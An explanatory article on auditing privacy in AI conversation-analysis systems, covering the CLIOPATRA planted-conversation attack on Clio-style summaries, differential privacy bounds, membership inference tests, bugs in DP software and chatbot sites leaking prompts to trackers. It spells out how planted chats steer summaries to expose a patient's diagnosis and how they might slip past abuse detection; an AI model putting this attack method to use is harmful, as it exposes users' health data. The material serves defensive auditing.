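Each tenfold increase in the number of conversations cut the number of exposed patients by a factor of three or four. If that trend continued, about 1% of patients would be exposed at 250,000 conversations, the size of each sample in Anthropic's pilot. This is a rough extrapolation from three points, the last of which is based on two patients.

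Precision was still 100% at 100,000 conversations, but it was based on only two guesses. Given five symptoms, guessing without the summaries was right 53% of the time, so it would get both right more than a quarter of the time. Precision also matters more in a large collection, because another bus driver with epilepsy could join the planted cluster instead of Marta, and the attacker may then attribute that driver's history to her.

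The researchers argue that a breach is serious even if it affects only two patients in a hundred, because those two are fully exposed. The European draft guidelines take the same view. The 2% rate applies only to people an attacker has targeted, and only if their chats and the planted ones are all in the data, so it does not imply that Anthropic's own releases expose 2% of users.

#### Planting more chats

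An attacker who doesn't know the minimum cluster size can plant more chats than necessary. At 100,000 conversations, 1,000 planted chats ended up in the same cluster as the target 9% of the time with the Claude models, compared with 5% for 49 planted chats.

But the model that writes the summary receives only 50 descriptions from the cluster. With 1,000 planted chats, the target's description has about a 5% chance of being among those 50. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly a one in 220 chance that the summariser receives the target's description. Planting too many chats therefore makes the summariser likely to miss the conversation that the attacker wants to expose.

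### The Imperial College audit

The Imperial College team acted as a different kind of attacker, one who could see only the finished clusters. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in credit. Anthropic reports that it could not identify any user or find any other violation of the threat model.

The team recognised one open-source project from a cluster's description, which shows how wording from conversations can reach the descriptions. When many people use the same tool, their conversations can contain some of the tool's own text, and this description had kept enough of it to identify the project. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation because the project has many unrelated users.

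That is fair, but the finding is still relevant to CLIOPATRA because distinctive wording passed through the first stage, the cluster summary and a manual review even though nobody was trying to get it through. Anthropic plans to run the team's linking method on its future releases.

The audit is good evidence that a capable stranger cannot easily identify people from these particular clusters. It did not test the planted-conversation attack, because by the time the team received the clusters it was too late to plant conversations.

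The two results are compatible because CLIOPATRA deliberately creates clusters in which one person wrote nearly all the conversations. Such clusters are unlikely in an ordinary sample, so a reader has no conversations to subtract.

### Whether the attack is worth the effort

Tamkin and colleagues did not mention planted conversations when they listed Clio's privacy risks in 2024. Anthropic discusses them in its 2026 threat model and concludes that the attack is possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Annamalai and colleagues think the attack will become more likely as Anthropic gives more people access to the results.

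Random sampling is Anthropic's best argument. Suppose a study draws one conversation in a thousand. The attacker must then send about 49,000 planted chats to get 49 into the sample. Marta's chat has only a one in a thousand chance of being drawn, however many chats the attacker plants. The number of planted chats in the sample would also vary by about seven either way, so the attacker could no longer treat a published cluster as a sign that Marta's chat was in it.

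However, the protection depends on the study. Researchers may ask for only certain kinds of conversation, and a study of medical chats might include a much larger share of those chats than a study of all conversations would.

Keeping the sampling window secret protects less than it seems to. Anthropic began working with its partners in February 2026 and drew the conversations from April and May. A dishonest partner would have known the research question and could have guessed roughly when to plant chats. In its threat model, Anthropic treats a malicious researcher and an outsider who plants conversations as separate threats, but one person could be both. Annamalai and colleagues describe a similar combination, in which an outsider plants the chats and a curious employee reads the results.

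This supports their point about access. For the pilot, Anthropic chose groups it already had relationships with. It hopes to expand the programme and has invited other researchers to apply (Anthropic, 2026). More studies would also give planted chats more chances to enter a sample.

#### Accounts and volume

The researchers also cite Anthropic's evidence that outsiders can send Claude very large numbers of messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign in which operators it links to Alibaba collected Claude's answers to train other models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

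Compared with that, 49,000 chats is a small number. But a large company's resources are little evidence of what Marta's employer could do. The pilot also excluded business customers and developers who use Claude through its API, so some of this traffic might not have been eligible for sampling.

Anthropic's safety staff also use Clio to look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and Tamkin and colleagues report that it exposed many accounts using an identical, complex prompt structure. Hundreds of planted chats about one patient could look much like such a group. Annamalai and colleagues varied the wording of their chats to avoid duplicate removal, but Clio groups chats by meaning, so this may not hide them from the safety staff. Even if Anthropic bans the accounts, it must also remove their chats from the sample before it writes the summaries.

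#### Changes to the pipeline

Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users, but an attacker could respond by opening more accounts. If the minimum rose from 50 to 500, the attacker would need 499 planted chats instead of 49. If the summariser's sample stayed at 50 descriptions, it would include the target's only one time in ten. Raising the minimum therefore helps most if Anthropic does not also enlarge the sample.

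Anthropic now also merges clusters that are too small to publish, while the researchers' copy deleted them. When small clusters are deleted, a planted cluster appears only if somebody joined it, and merging removes that signal. But merging might also combine the planted chats with a small cluster that contains the target. Nobody has published a test of either effect.

### A test that would settle it

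The dispute depends on how often planted chats reach a sample and how often they then expose someone. Anthropic can measure both with invented users.

For the first, Anthropic could hire a team to open accounts as an outsider would and send chats over several months, without telling the staff who look for abuse. Some of the team should know only what the public knows, and others what a research partner knows. Anthropic would then count how many accounts stayed open and how many of their chats, including those of the invented targets, entered a real study's sample. It would have to remove all the planted chats from the sample before writing the study's summaries.

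For the second, Anthropic could add invented targets and planted chats directly to test copies of a full-size sample, then run its current models with the current minimum sizes and the checker switched on. It should assign each target's disease at random, so that guessing succeeds at a known rate. It should also leave out some targets' own chats, to measure how often the attacker names a disease when there is nothing to find. Reviewers should read the resulting summaries mixed in with ordinary ones, without knowing which are which.

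By the rule of three, 3,000 targets with no successful attack would put the success rate below 0.1%. With a minimum of 50, a sample of 250,000 conversations could hold 50 targets and their planted chats, which together would make up 1% of the sample. Testing all 3,000 targets would then take 60 runs and cost about $7,500 at Anthropic's 2024 estimate of $0.0005 per conversation, not counting the reviewers' time. Annamalai and colleagues warn that several sets of planted chats in one run might affect one another, so Anthropic should also do some runs with a single target.

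Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that an attack on one person succeeds. Anthropic is right to consider the attack impractical if an attacker needs 49,000 chats for a one in 50,000 chance of learning Marta's diagnosis. But if a research partner with a few hundred accounts can expose one target in a hundred, the attack is practical, and Anthropic should change the pipeline before giving more researchers access.

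## What an audit result says about the success of a real attack

Marta wants to know how likely her employer is to learn about her epilepsy. An audit measures how well a particular attack worked under test conditions, so she cannot read that likelihood directly from the result. What she can conclude depends on whether the attack succeeded and whether the company also has a mathematical proof that covers attacks nobody has tried.

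### What a successful or failed attack proves

If a test attack does better than chance can explain, the output leaks, even if a later attack fails. If the test attack fails, the company knows only that this attack failed. When Panda and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model, they found about 4% of the canaries when they used random ones, but half when they used better ones.

A failed attack is more reassuring when the attacker was strong, because people with less knowledge or access would probably fail too. This is one reason to agree with Annamalai and colleagues that audits are most informative when they assume an attacker more capable than the most practical one. But a strong attacker's success is weaker evidence that an ordinary attacker would succeed. A company might detect Marta's chat in a model's training data using 128 reference models trained on the rest of its private data. That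 would prove that the model leaks, but her employer has neither the data nor the computing power to do the same.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes auditing as using the differential privacy inequality in reverse. A proven ε limits how well any membership test can do, while the measured success of one test gives a lower bound on ε. If auditors report a lower bound of 1, the true ε might be 1, 10 or infinite. If a company put the audited 1 into a formula for the highest possible attack success, a real attack could still exceed the result.

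A proven ε also holds when the attacker has planted conversations. As Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues explain in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025), the guarantee already allows for an attacker who knows every record except one, so it makes no difference if the attacker wrote those records. The proof covers only the output it describes, and only if the software does what the proof assumes.

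### From ε to the chance of a correct guess

Suppose an attacker knows that Marta's chat is in the data but not which disease it mentions. Let x_a be the data if the chat mentions epilepsy, and x_b the same data if it mentions some other disease b. These datasets differ by the replacement of one record. If δ is zero and ε limits the effect of a replacement, then for every output o and every disease b,

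Pr[M(x_a) = o] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x_b) = o]

Bayes' rule gives the attacker's odds on epilepsy after seeing the output:

odds after = odds before × Pr[o if epilepsy] / Pr[o if another disease]

The probability on the bottom is a weighted average over all the other diseases. Each term in that average is at least e^(−ε) times the probability on top, so the fraction cannot exceed e^ε. Therefore

odds after ≤ e^ε × odds before

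In the CLIOPATRA experiment, guessing without the summaries was right 22% of the time. That corresponds to odds of 0.22/0.78, or about 0.28. With ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 0.77, which is a probability of 43%. With ε = 4, they can rise to 15.4, or 94%. A stranger who starts with a 1% chance of being right has further to go:

| ε for replacing a record | Limit for a stranger starting at 1% | Limit for an attacker starting at 22% |
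|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 24% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 43% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 68% |
| 4 | 36% | 94% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.9% |

Many systems, including Urania, define ε by adding or removing a record. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so the ε in the table can be twice the published value. A published ε of 1 then allows 68% instead of 43%, and a published ε of 4 allows 99.9%. If the guarantee covers single conversations and Marta had ten conversations about her illness, the limit is even weaker.

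The starting odds have to include whatever the attacker could learn from other people's records. If Marta's brother tells the assistant that epilepsy runs in the family, the output may reveal the family history whether or not Marta's own chat is in the data. The 22% is also an average over patients, and the starting odds would be higher for someone with a very distinctive symptom.

### Tighter limits from the whole error curve

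These limits are often much too pessimistic, because a single ε describes only the most revealing output a system could produce. Kulynych and colleagues get closer to the real risk by using the whole curve from f-differential privacy, which gives the lowest share of members that any attack can miss at each false positive rate. If f is that curve, and the baseline is the attacker's chance of being right without the output, then

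success rate ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

The same formula applies to singling someone out, inferring an attribute and reconstructing a record. It holds without any doubling, whether the guarantee concerns replacing a record or adding or removing one.

Using the full privacy curve instead of a single pair of ε and δ can greatly lower the limit on an attacker's success. Steinke and colleagues analysed a simple Gaussian-noise system with ε = 4.38 at δ = 0.00001. For an attacker whose success rate starts at 22%, the limit is 99% if the auditor knows only those two numbers, but 59% with the full curve for Gaussian noise.

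Kulynych and colleagues applied their method to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which the Census Bureau released with ε = 10.6. In the worst case, the release could raise an attacker's success rate by more than 99 percentage points according to a standard calculation, 73 points according to an earlier, more careful method, and 52 points according to theirs.

A tighter limit also lets a company add less noise for the same protection. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify text as positive or negative, and required that training raise an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record by at most 15 percentage points. Under the older analysis, meeting that requirement took so much noise that the classifier was right only 52% of the time. Under their analysis, it took about 20% less noise, and accuracy rose to 70%.

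The formula limits how often an attack succeeds overall, but it doesn't limit how sure an attacker can be after seeing a particular output. An attacker who guesses only when the output is unusually revealing may be right more than 59% of the time. The limit on the odds applies to that attacker, though it can fail in rare cases if δ is above zero.

An attacker's possible gain also depends on the baseline. In the Gaussian example, a stranger with a 1% baseline can reach about 9%, a gain of eight points, while an attacker with a 22% baseline can gain 37 points. A company could make its system look safer by reporting only the stranger's gain. Kulynych and colleagues warn against this and give a limit on the gain for the worst possible baseline, which is 38 points here. For data on the public internet, where colleagues and relatives can read it, I would expect a company to report that figure.

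### CLIOPATRA against Urania

Annamalai and colleagues also ran their planted-conversation attack on a simplified copy of Urania, the differentially private summary system. These are the attacker's precision figures, meaning the share of its guesses that were right:

| Models running the copy | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
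| Llama | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

With ε = 25, the attack's precision fell by about half or more for every family of models, even though that value formally guarantees almost nothing. It allows the attacker's odds to grow by a factor of 72 billion, enough to turn a 22% guess into near certainty.

Urania's noisy keyword counts help explain this. Suppose the planted chats name no disease, so the true count is 1 for Marta's epilepsy and 0 for the other 46 diseases on the list. Suppose also that half of the ε of 25 goes to the keyword counts and that each chat can contribute five keywords. The noise then raises each wrong disease's count to 1 or more about 7.6% of the time, so three or four of the 46 typically reach epilepsy's true count, and the attacker cannot tell which disease came from a real chat. With ε = 50, all the wrong diseases stay below 1 about 73% of the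 time, which fits the higher precision in the table.

The stated ε is so large partly because it has to cover everything Marta's chat could affect, including all five keywords and the positions of the clusters. Her disease is only one of those keywords, and in this example, swapping it for another disease changes two counts by one each. If the clusters stay the same, the swap can multiply the attacker's odds by at most about 148, which is still a weak limit but far below 72 billion.

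#### How far to trust the result

The attack was not designed for noisy output. In the published pseudocode, if a summary names several diseases, the text search keeps the one that comes last on the attacker's list. This hardly matters on Clio, where a summary of the planted cluster usually names one disease. On Urania, an attacker who compared the named diseases with Marta's symptoms would probably do better than the published attack.

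The copy of Urania was also simpler than the original. It found keywords by searching the text instead of asking a language model, and joined them to form the summary. It also published clusters of any size, so a planted cluster appeared even when the target's chat had ended up elsewhere, and the noise could then add a disease to its summary that nobody in the cluster had mentioned. The original drops small clusters, which might remove some of these false results and raise the attacker's precision.

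Annamalai and colleagues give no abstention rates for these runs, so the table does not show how many patients the attack exposed. They also do not give the success rate of guessing without the summaries. If the attacker knew five symptoms, as in most of their later experiments, guessing alone would have been right about 53% of the time. Every figure for ε = 25 is below that, so the attacker might have done better by ignoring Urania's output.

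Some of Urania's protection may come from its design rather than its noise, because its summariser never reads the conversations and so planted instructions cannot reach it as they can in Clio. The 100% precision with Qwen at ε = 50 suggests that the design is not enough by itself. Repeating the test with the noise turned off would help separate the two effects.

#### Using noise without a meaningful guarantee

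*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compared five informal defences for image classifiers with DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise. The researchers kept every classifier at least 88% accurate, which left DP-SGD with too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. When they attacked each defence with a method adapted to it, DP-SGD still leaked less than the other five.

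A company therefore has good reason to add noise even if it can't add enough to reach a small ε. In the CLIOPATRA tests, the automated privacy checker rejected none of the revealing summaries, whereas noise at ε = 25 made most of the attacker's guesses wrong or no better than a coin flip. But the company should describe this as a measured defence against one attack, since it cannot tell users that an ε of 25 will protect them from other attacks.

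Adding noise also loses topics. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Urania kept 91% of the topics without noise but only 72% at ε = 17. The privacy consultant Ted suggested that Clio might not need differential privacy, since Anthropic probably protected the results well, sampled the conversations and did not share the data publicly. He wanted the company to make that argument explicitly instead of presenting the design as private in itself. Anthropic has since published summaries from its research pilot, so the argument that results stay internal no longer applies to those summaries.

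### How averages hide the people most at risk

Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate because average accuracy can hide an attack that exposes a few people. Aerni and colleagues showed that this rate can also hide such an attack because it still averages over everyone in the data.

The simplest example is a program that publishes whether one particular person's record is in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy, but in a test on 50,000 records the leak adds only a few thousandths of a percentage point to the true positive rate. Adding more records makes the program look even safer, although the person is just as exposed.

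To see whether real models behave this way, the researchers used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the same 50,000 photographs. They first measured the attack in the usual way, over all the photographs together, and it found 4% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Then they measured the attack on each photograph separately, setting the photograph's threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged it in at most 0.1% of the models trained without it. The attack correctly identified the most exposed photograph as a member in 99.9% of the models trained on it.

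The photographs most at risk had wrong labels, were ambiguous or showed something unusual, such as a boat on land. The average over the 500 most exposed was only 63%, because the risk fell quickly after the first few. Averaging over a small group of vulnerable records is therefore not enough to find the worst case.

Few companies could train the thousands of models needed to measure how exposed each record is. Aerni and colleagues instead trained 64 models and planted 500 canaries that imitated the most exposed records. When the canaries were deliberately mislabelled photographs, their measured exposure came close to that of the most exposed real photograph. For conversations, the equivalent canaries would be as unusual as the strangest real chats. The company should report the canary results separately from the average for ordinary users.

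#### Evidence from medical models

Later research has found the same unevenness among patients. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) cites work by Knolle and colleagues (*Nature*, August 2026) in which membership inference was almost perfect for some patients.

The paper adds that training on a patient's old records changes a model's predictions for that patient's later records, which were not in its training data. This can happen even when the patient's health has changed. The paper is mainly about misdiagnosis, but if chat models behave similarly, a message that Marta writes next year could help reveal that a company trained on her earlier ones. A test that checks only the exact chats in the training data would miss this.

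#### Tests that exaggerate the risk

Some common test designs instead overstate how well an attack would work. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) examines the usual practice of training every reference model on a random half of one fixed collection. Any two of those halves share many records, so the models are more alike than models trained on fresh data would be. Their losses on a given chat therefore vary too little, which makes the difference between members and non-members look clearer than it is.

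When each model trains on half of the collection, the variance can be about half its correct value. An attack with a true AUC of 0.70 would then appear to have an AUC of about 0.77. The simplest proposed correction rescales the variance according to the share of the collection that each model uses. It needs no extra training, but it can overcorrect when some of the variation comes from the training process rather than the choice of data.

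They also found that using one threshold for everyone overstated the average true positive rate in their experiments. An overall false positive rate of 1% may combine a rate near zero for most people with a much higher one for a few. Comparing each record's score with the scores it gets from models that did not train on it corrects this, because the same threshold then gives each person the same false positive rate.

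Neither correction removes the need to check the risk to individual users, because a company can overestimate the average risk and still miss a user whose chat is easy to detect.

### A near-chance score and a precise attack

Tests of Clio-style summaries seem to give conflicting results. Liu and colleagues ran a membership test on their simplified version of Clio and got an AUC of 0.58, which is close to chance. Annamalai and colleagues later attacked a closer copy of Clio and, with the Claude models, named the right disease in all 17 cases where the attacker made a guess.

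The measures alone could account for much of that difference. *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that an attack can have a modest AUC and still be a severe breach if it reliably exposes a small group. Suppose a membership attack identifies 17% of members with certainty and reveals nothing about anyone else. A random member is certain to outscore a random non-member in 17% of comparisons, and chance decides the other 83%. The AUC is 0.17 + 0.83/2, or 0.585, which is almost exactly the score that looked harmless.

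This does not mean that the earlier test had found such a group, because the attackers were doing different things:

| | Membership test | CLIOPATRA |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Was this chat in the data? | Which disease does the chat mention? |
| What the attacker knew | The whole sensitive chat | Age, gender and one symptom |
| What the attacker did | Compared the chat with the finished summaries | Planted 49 chats, then read the summaries |
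| Conversations from other people | 99 | 1,000 |
| Minimum cluster size | None | 50 |
| Instruction to remove personal details | No | Yes |

CLIOPATRA succeeded with less knowledge of the target and against more protections, which suggests that it worked because the attacker planted conversations. The membership test had a powerful attacker in one sense, since the testers knew every conversation in the data, but the attack did not use the other 99 conversations.

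A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same pipeline with the same invented patients. It would report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate for one attack, and the precision and abstention rate for the other. It should also include a version of CLIOPATRA in which the attacker plants nothing. If that version fails and the full attack succeeds, the company will know that its summaries are much safer from people who only read them than from people who can also add to the data.

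## What is lost when an audit step is left out

A company with limited time and money will skip some of these tests. It will then miss any leaks that only the skipped tests would have caught.

### The automated privacy checker

Clio's automated privacy checker did very well in one published test and failed completely in another. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues ran the successful test on 1,237 cluster summaries. They took 607 harmless summaries from a real run of Clio and made 630 revealing ones by inserting fictional details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into harmless text. The checker classified 98% of the summaries correctly. Even if all of the roughly 25 mistakes were missed leaks, it caught about 96% of the revealing summaries.

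Annamalai and colleagues later gave the checker 163 summaries from which CLIOPATRA had extracted a patient's disease. The checker flagged none of them and gave 58% the top grade of 5. The summaries came from the version of the attack that does not hide the patient's age, gender or symptoms. By the rule of three, the checker probably catches fewer than 2% of such leaks.

#### What the checker looks for

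The checker's instructions cover such leaks in principle, because they reserve the lowest grade for names, locations and other details, including "information that could identify an individual or small number of individuals". But most of the prompt concerns names and places. Six of its 12 graded examples have a failing grade, and all six name a person, place, business or programme. None shows how several ordinary facts can together identify someone.

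The checker's explanations for its high grades fit this pattern: the summaries contained no names or locations, many people share an age and gender, and the symptoms were generic. These points hold for each fact by itself, but Marta's age, job and illness together could still identify her.

The Clio paper defines private information much more broadly than Clio's prompts do, as Annamalai and colleagues point out. This weakens the possible defence that the prompts never list age, gender or illness among the things to hide. Annamalai and colleagues also used CLIOPATRA to extract random access keys, which the checker should recognise as private, but they report no checker results for those summaries. Those results would show whether the checker fails only on leaks without an obvious identifier.

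Better instructions would solve only part of the problem, because the text of a summary does not show how many people supplied each detail. A pipeline could count the accounts behind each detail and remove any detail that comes from too few. In the ordinary version of CLIOPATRA, only the target's chat names the disease, so this filter should block the attack. An attacker might respond by naming diseases in the planted chats too, so the filter would need its own test.

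#### Newer models

The 98% result applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic has since withdrawn that model, so Annamalai and colleagues had to use others. They tried two checkers on each set of summaries, one from the same family as the model that wrote the summaries (Qwen, Gemma, Llama or Claude) and one based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both checkers scored zero on every set.

Since a more powerful model made no difference, the problem probably lies in the instructions or in information the checker does not receive. A newer model might still do better, but a company would have to test it before relying on it. Anthropic told the researchers that it was exploring better filtering of sensitive content in the first stage and in the cluster summaries. That could help more than a better checker, because a summary cannot reveal a disease that was left out of it.

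A company that removes the checker therefore loses real protection against names and addresses accidentally included in summaries, but almost none against CLIOPATRA. How much that protection matters depends on how often such details reach the summaries. In Clio's 2024 evaluation, every cluster summary scored 4 or 5, so the checker would not have removed any.

### Measuring what a step contributes

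To measure how well an audit step works, testers can give it outputs they know are leaks and count how many it catches. The test needs a fair number of leaks to give a precise estimate. If a checker catches 6 leaks out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 26% to 88%, so it might miss most leaks or catch most of them. If it catches 60 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 50% and 70%.

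The leaks used to test the checker should also be ones that got past the earlier steps. Suppose the model that writes the summaries lets 10% of private details through, and the checker misses 2% of the details that testers insert by hand. Multiplying the two gives a final leak rate of 0.2%, but this assumes that the checker catches details the first model missed as reliably as it catches inserted ones. If both models miss the same details, the real rate could be close to 10%.

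Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio's layers as "defense in depth", which works only if the layers miss different leaks. The private details in their test's 630 revealing summaries had never passed through the earlier stages. CLIOPATRA's 163 summaries are a better test of what the checker adds, because they mentioned diseases that had made it through those stages.

#### When leaks are rare

About half the summaries in the 2024 test were revealing, but the share should be far smaller in a real run. Suppose one summary in 1,000 leaks, and the checker misclassifies 2% of leaks and 2% of harmless summaries. Out of 100,000 summaries, it would catch 98 of the 100 leaks but also flag 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct.

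If the pipeline drops every flagged summary, it loses only 2% of the harmless ones. False alarms are a bigger problem if staff have to review the flags, because they would read about 20 harmless summaries for every leak and might start approving flagged summaries out of habit.

The share of summaries flagged is also a poor estimate of the leak rate. In this example the checker flags 2.1% of summaries, about 21 times the share that actually leak. Testers could subtract the expected false alarms, but they would need to know the false alarm rate very precisely. If they believed it was 1.9% instead of 2%, they would estimate two leaks per 1,000 summaries instead of one, and if they believed it was 2.1%, they would estimate none.

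#### Using one checker as both filter and yardstick

A company that filters its output with a checker should not use the same checker to measure the leaks that remain. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 summaries leak. A good checker removes 90 of the leaks, a poor one removes 10, and a useless one removes none. If each checker then checks the remaining summaries, it finds almost nothing, because it has already removed whatever it would flag. All three pipelines get a near-perfect score, although 10, 90 and 100 leaks remain in their summaries.

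The CLIOPATRA summaries are a real example. The checker flagged none of the 163 as leaking, but the researchers knew that all of them did because they had chosen the diseases themselves.

Planted facts are therefore the best measure of leakage. People or a different model can also grade summaries of real conversations, but the results with Sonnet 4.5 suggest that a different model with the same instructions may make the same mistakes. Developers can also make the checker's grades unreliable by adjusting the pipeline's other prompts until those grades improve. The pipeline may then leak just as much in ways that the checker does not detect.

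### Statistical tests of differentially private software

An error in differentially private software can go unnoticed for years. The model trains normally and the documentation gives a small ε, but the software adds too little noise to achieve it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), researchers have found bugs in many implementations, including some that break the privacy guarantee completely. They found some of the bugs by reading the code, but a statistical test can expose an error even if nobody knows where to look, by detecting more leakage than the claimed ε allows.

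#### A claimed ε of 0.21

In the best-known case, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited backpropagation clipping, a training method whose developers had reported a very accurate classifier of handwritten digits with an ε of 0.21 (*Debugging Differential Privacy*, 2022). The auditors trained 100,000 models on the standard set of 60,000 digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image, then used each model's loss on that image to guess whether the model had trained on it.

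The attack flagged 4.92% of the models that had trained on the image and 0.17% of those that had not. Under the claimed ε of 0.21, the true positive rate could be at most about 1.23 times the false positive rate, ignoring a tiny allowance for δ, but it was 28 times as high. Even after a very cautious allowance for chance, the true ε had to be above 2.79. An attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 55% sure that the image was used in training if ε is 0.21, but could become 94% sure if it is 2.79.

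The error arose because the software capped each image's influence after dividing it by the batch size, 4,096, but calculated the noise as if it had applied the cap first, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier projects with very similar mistakes. They estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

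Auditors may not need that many models. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* used a one-run method, with access to the training process, on a version of DP-SGD with the same mistake and found it much less private than claimed at every privacy setting tested. Smaller errors require a more precise test. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) deliberately added slightly too little noise, so that the true ε was 1.57 instead of the reported 1.27, and detected the difference by using the whole error curve.

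#### Audits from 2024 to 2026

Later audits found the same problem in other projects. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (2024) examined six implementations of PATE-GAN, a method for generating synthetic data. PATE-GAN trains several "teacher" models on separate parts of the real data, so that each person's record can influence only one of them. All six implementations leaked far more than their claimed ε of 1 allowed, even though the attackers saw only the synthetic data. The audit could not have shown an ε above about 4.7, so the true values may be higher.

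The researchers then read the code and found 19 privacy violations. One program used ^ to raise a number to a power, which is not what the symbol does in Python. In another, an indexing error gave every teacher model the same part of the data. Several read the smallest and largest values from the real records without adding noise, which could reveal, for example, the age of the oldest patient in a medical dataset.

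Sometimes code works as its developers intended but doesn't match the algorithm in its privacy proof. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that each record is independently selected at random for each batch. Many developers instead shuffle the data and split it into fixed-size batches, which they find faster. They often still report the ε for random selection, because nobody has worked out the exact value for shuffling. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) found an ε of at least 3.46 for an image classifier trained on shuffled batches of 100 with a claimed ε of 1.

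With batches of 1,000, the same kind of audit gave only 0.96, so it found no violation. The gap often appeared only with small batches and a strong attacker. The researchers had to train many models because they considered one-run audits too imprecise for this purpose.

They found bigger relative gaps in two variations on shuffling. One shuffles only part of the data at a time, and the other groups records into batches and then shuffles the batches. About 2.6% of the public code projects for non-private training that they examined used one of these variations. A developer who adds differential privacy to such a project could inherit the problem without knowing it.

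| Software | Claimed ε | Audited or actual ε |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation clipping | 0.21 | Above 2.79 |
| Six implementations of PATE-GAN | 1 | Well above 1 in all six |
| DP-SGD with shuffling, batches of 100 | 1 | At least 3.46 |
| DP-SGD with shuffling, batches of 1,000 | 1 | At least 0.96 |
| DP-SGD with partial shuffling | 0.1 | At least 0.29 |
| DP-SGD with batches formed before shuffling | 0.1 | At least 1.00 |
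| MOSTLY AI's synthetic data engine | ε | Up to 2ε |

The last row comes from *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, which tests the internal steps of a program. It runs the program on two datasets that differ by one record, using the same random numbers both times, and compares the values that enter each noise-adding step. If one record changes a value by more than the program allows for, the program adds too little noise. This test takes far less computing power than attacking the finished output, and it shows which step is at fault.

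The researchers audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations, even though they stopped at the first bug in each implementation. MOSTLY AI's engine could run two noisy calculations on the same column, each using the full ε, and report only one. Synthcity added no noise under one combination of settings. AIM, an algorithm that generates synthetic tables, passed in three libraries but failed in a fourth, dpmm, which computed the range of possible values from the private data. A company therefore cannot rely on an audit of someone else's implementation of the same algorithm.

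Errors in the mathematics are harder to find by checking the code, because the code may match the published algorithm perfectly. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) argues that the standard analysis is wrong for versions of DP-SGD that normalise their updates, and its audits found more leakage than that analysis allows. That comparison used only four records, because the auditing method does not yet work well on large datasets. The result is evidence against the analysis, but it doesn't show how much a full-sized model would leak.

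An audit can also give a company better grounds for trusting its software. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (2026) reports the first tight audit, at strong privacy settings, of these two methods for generating synthetic tables. In a tight audit, the measured leakage comes close to the theoretical limit, so even a modest error in the software should push the leakage over that limit. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) similarly recommends attacking the final model or dataset to test the whole system. Without an audit, a company cannot see when two models with the same ε leak quite different amounts, which the paper notes can happen if their developers chose different batch sizes or learning rates.

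### The website around the assistant

None of these tests would notice if the assistant's web page sent Marta's words to an advertising company. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for this on 42 chatbot sites in May 2026 and published the results in October. They found that 21 sent the titles of conversations to outside tracking companies, and nine sent users' exact prompts. (Both counts include two modes of one site, iAsk.)

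Most of these leaks came from ordinary tracking software. An assistant usually gives each chat a title based on the user's first message, and many sites also use that title for the web page. Trackers such as Google Analytics and Meta Pixel record page titles to show site owners what visitors look at. A page title on a shop's website might be "Men's Running Shoes", while one on Marta's assistant might be "Telling an employer about epilepsy".

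Some sites exposed the prompt itself. You.com put it in the page's web address, which trackers also record. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, it was copied from the text box by Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records what visitors do on a page so that the site's owner can replay it. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan and Vekaria, 2026) found that three of 20 chatbots sent Clarity readable pieces of both prompts and replies.

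Many trackers could also identify the user. Of the 21 leaks that Bekos and colleagues found, 19 came from services that also sent the user's e-mail address to a tracking company, and in 15 cases the same company received both the address and the conversation title or prompt. Some sites sent only a hash of the address, but a company that already has the address can compute the same hash and match the two.

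Differential privacy in the model would not protect Marta here, since the title leaves her browser before any training. A review of the company's documents might not help either, because several of the leaking sites stated in their privacy policies that they did not sell or share user data for targeted advertising.

#### Testing a chat page

The leak is easy to test for. Bekos and colleagues created accounts, typed prewritten prompts, and searched all of the browser's outgoing traffic for the prompt, the title and the e-mail address. A company can do the same with an invented user and a canary phrase. It should also search for encoded and hashed versions, which a search for the exact text would miss.

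Testers need to do more than send one message. In a separate experiment on nine leaking sites, the researchers tried one action at a time. Six sites leaked as soon as the user sent a prompt, but the other three leaked only when the user opened an earlier chat, so an audit that stopped after the first reply would have passed them. On Writesonic, deleting a chat sent its title to Google.

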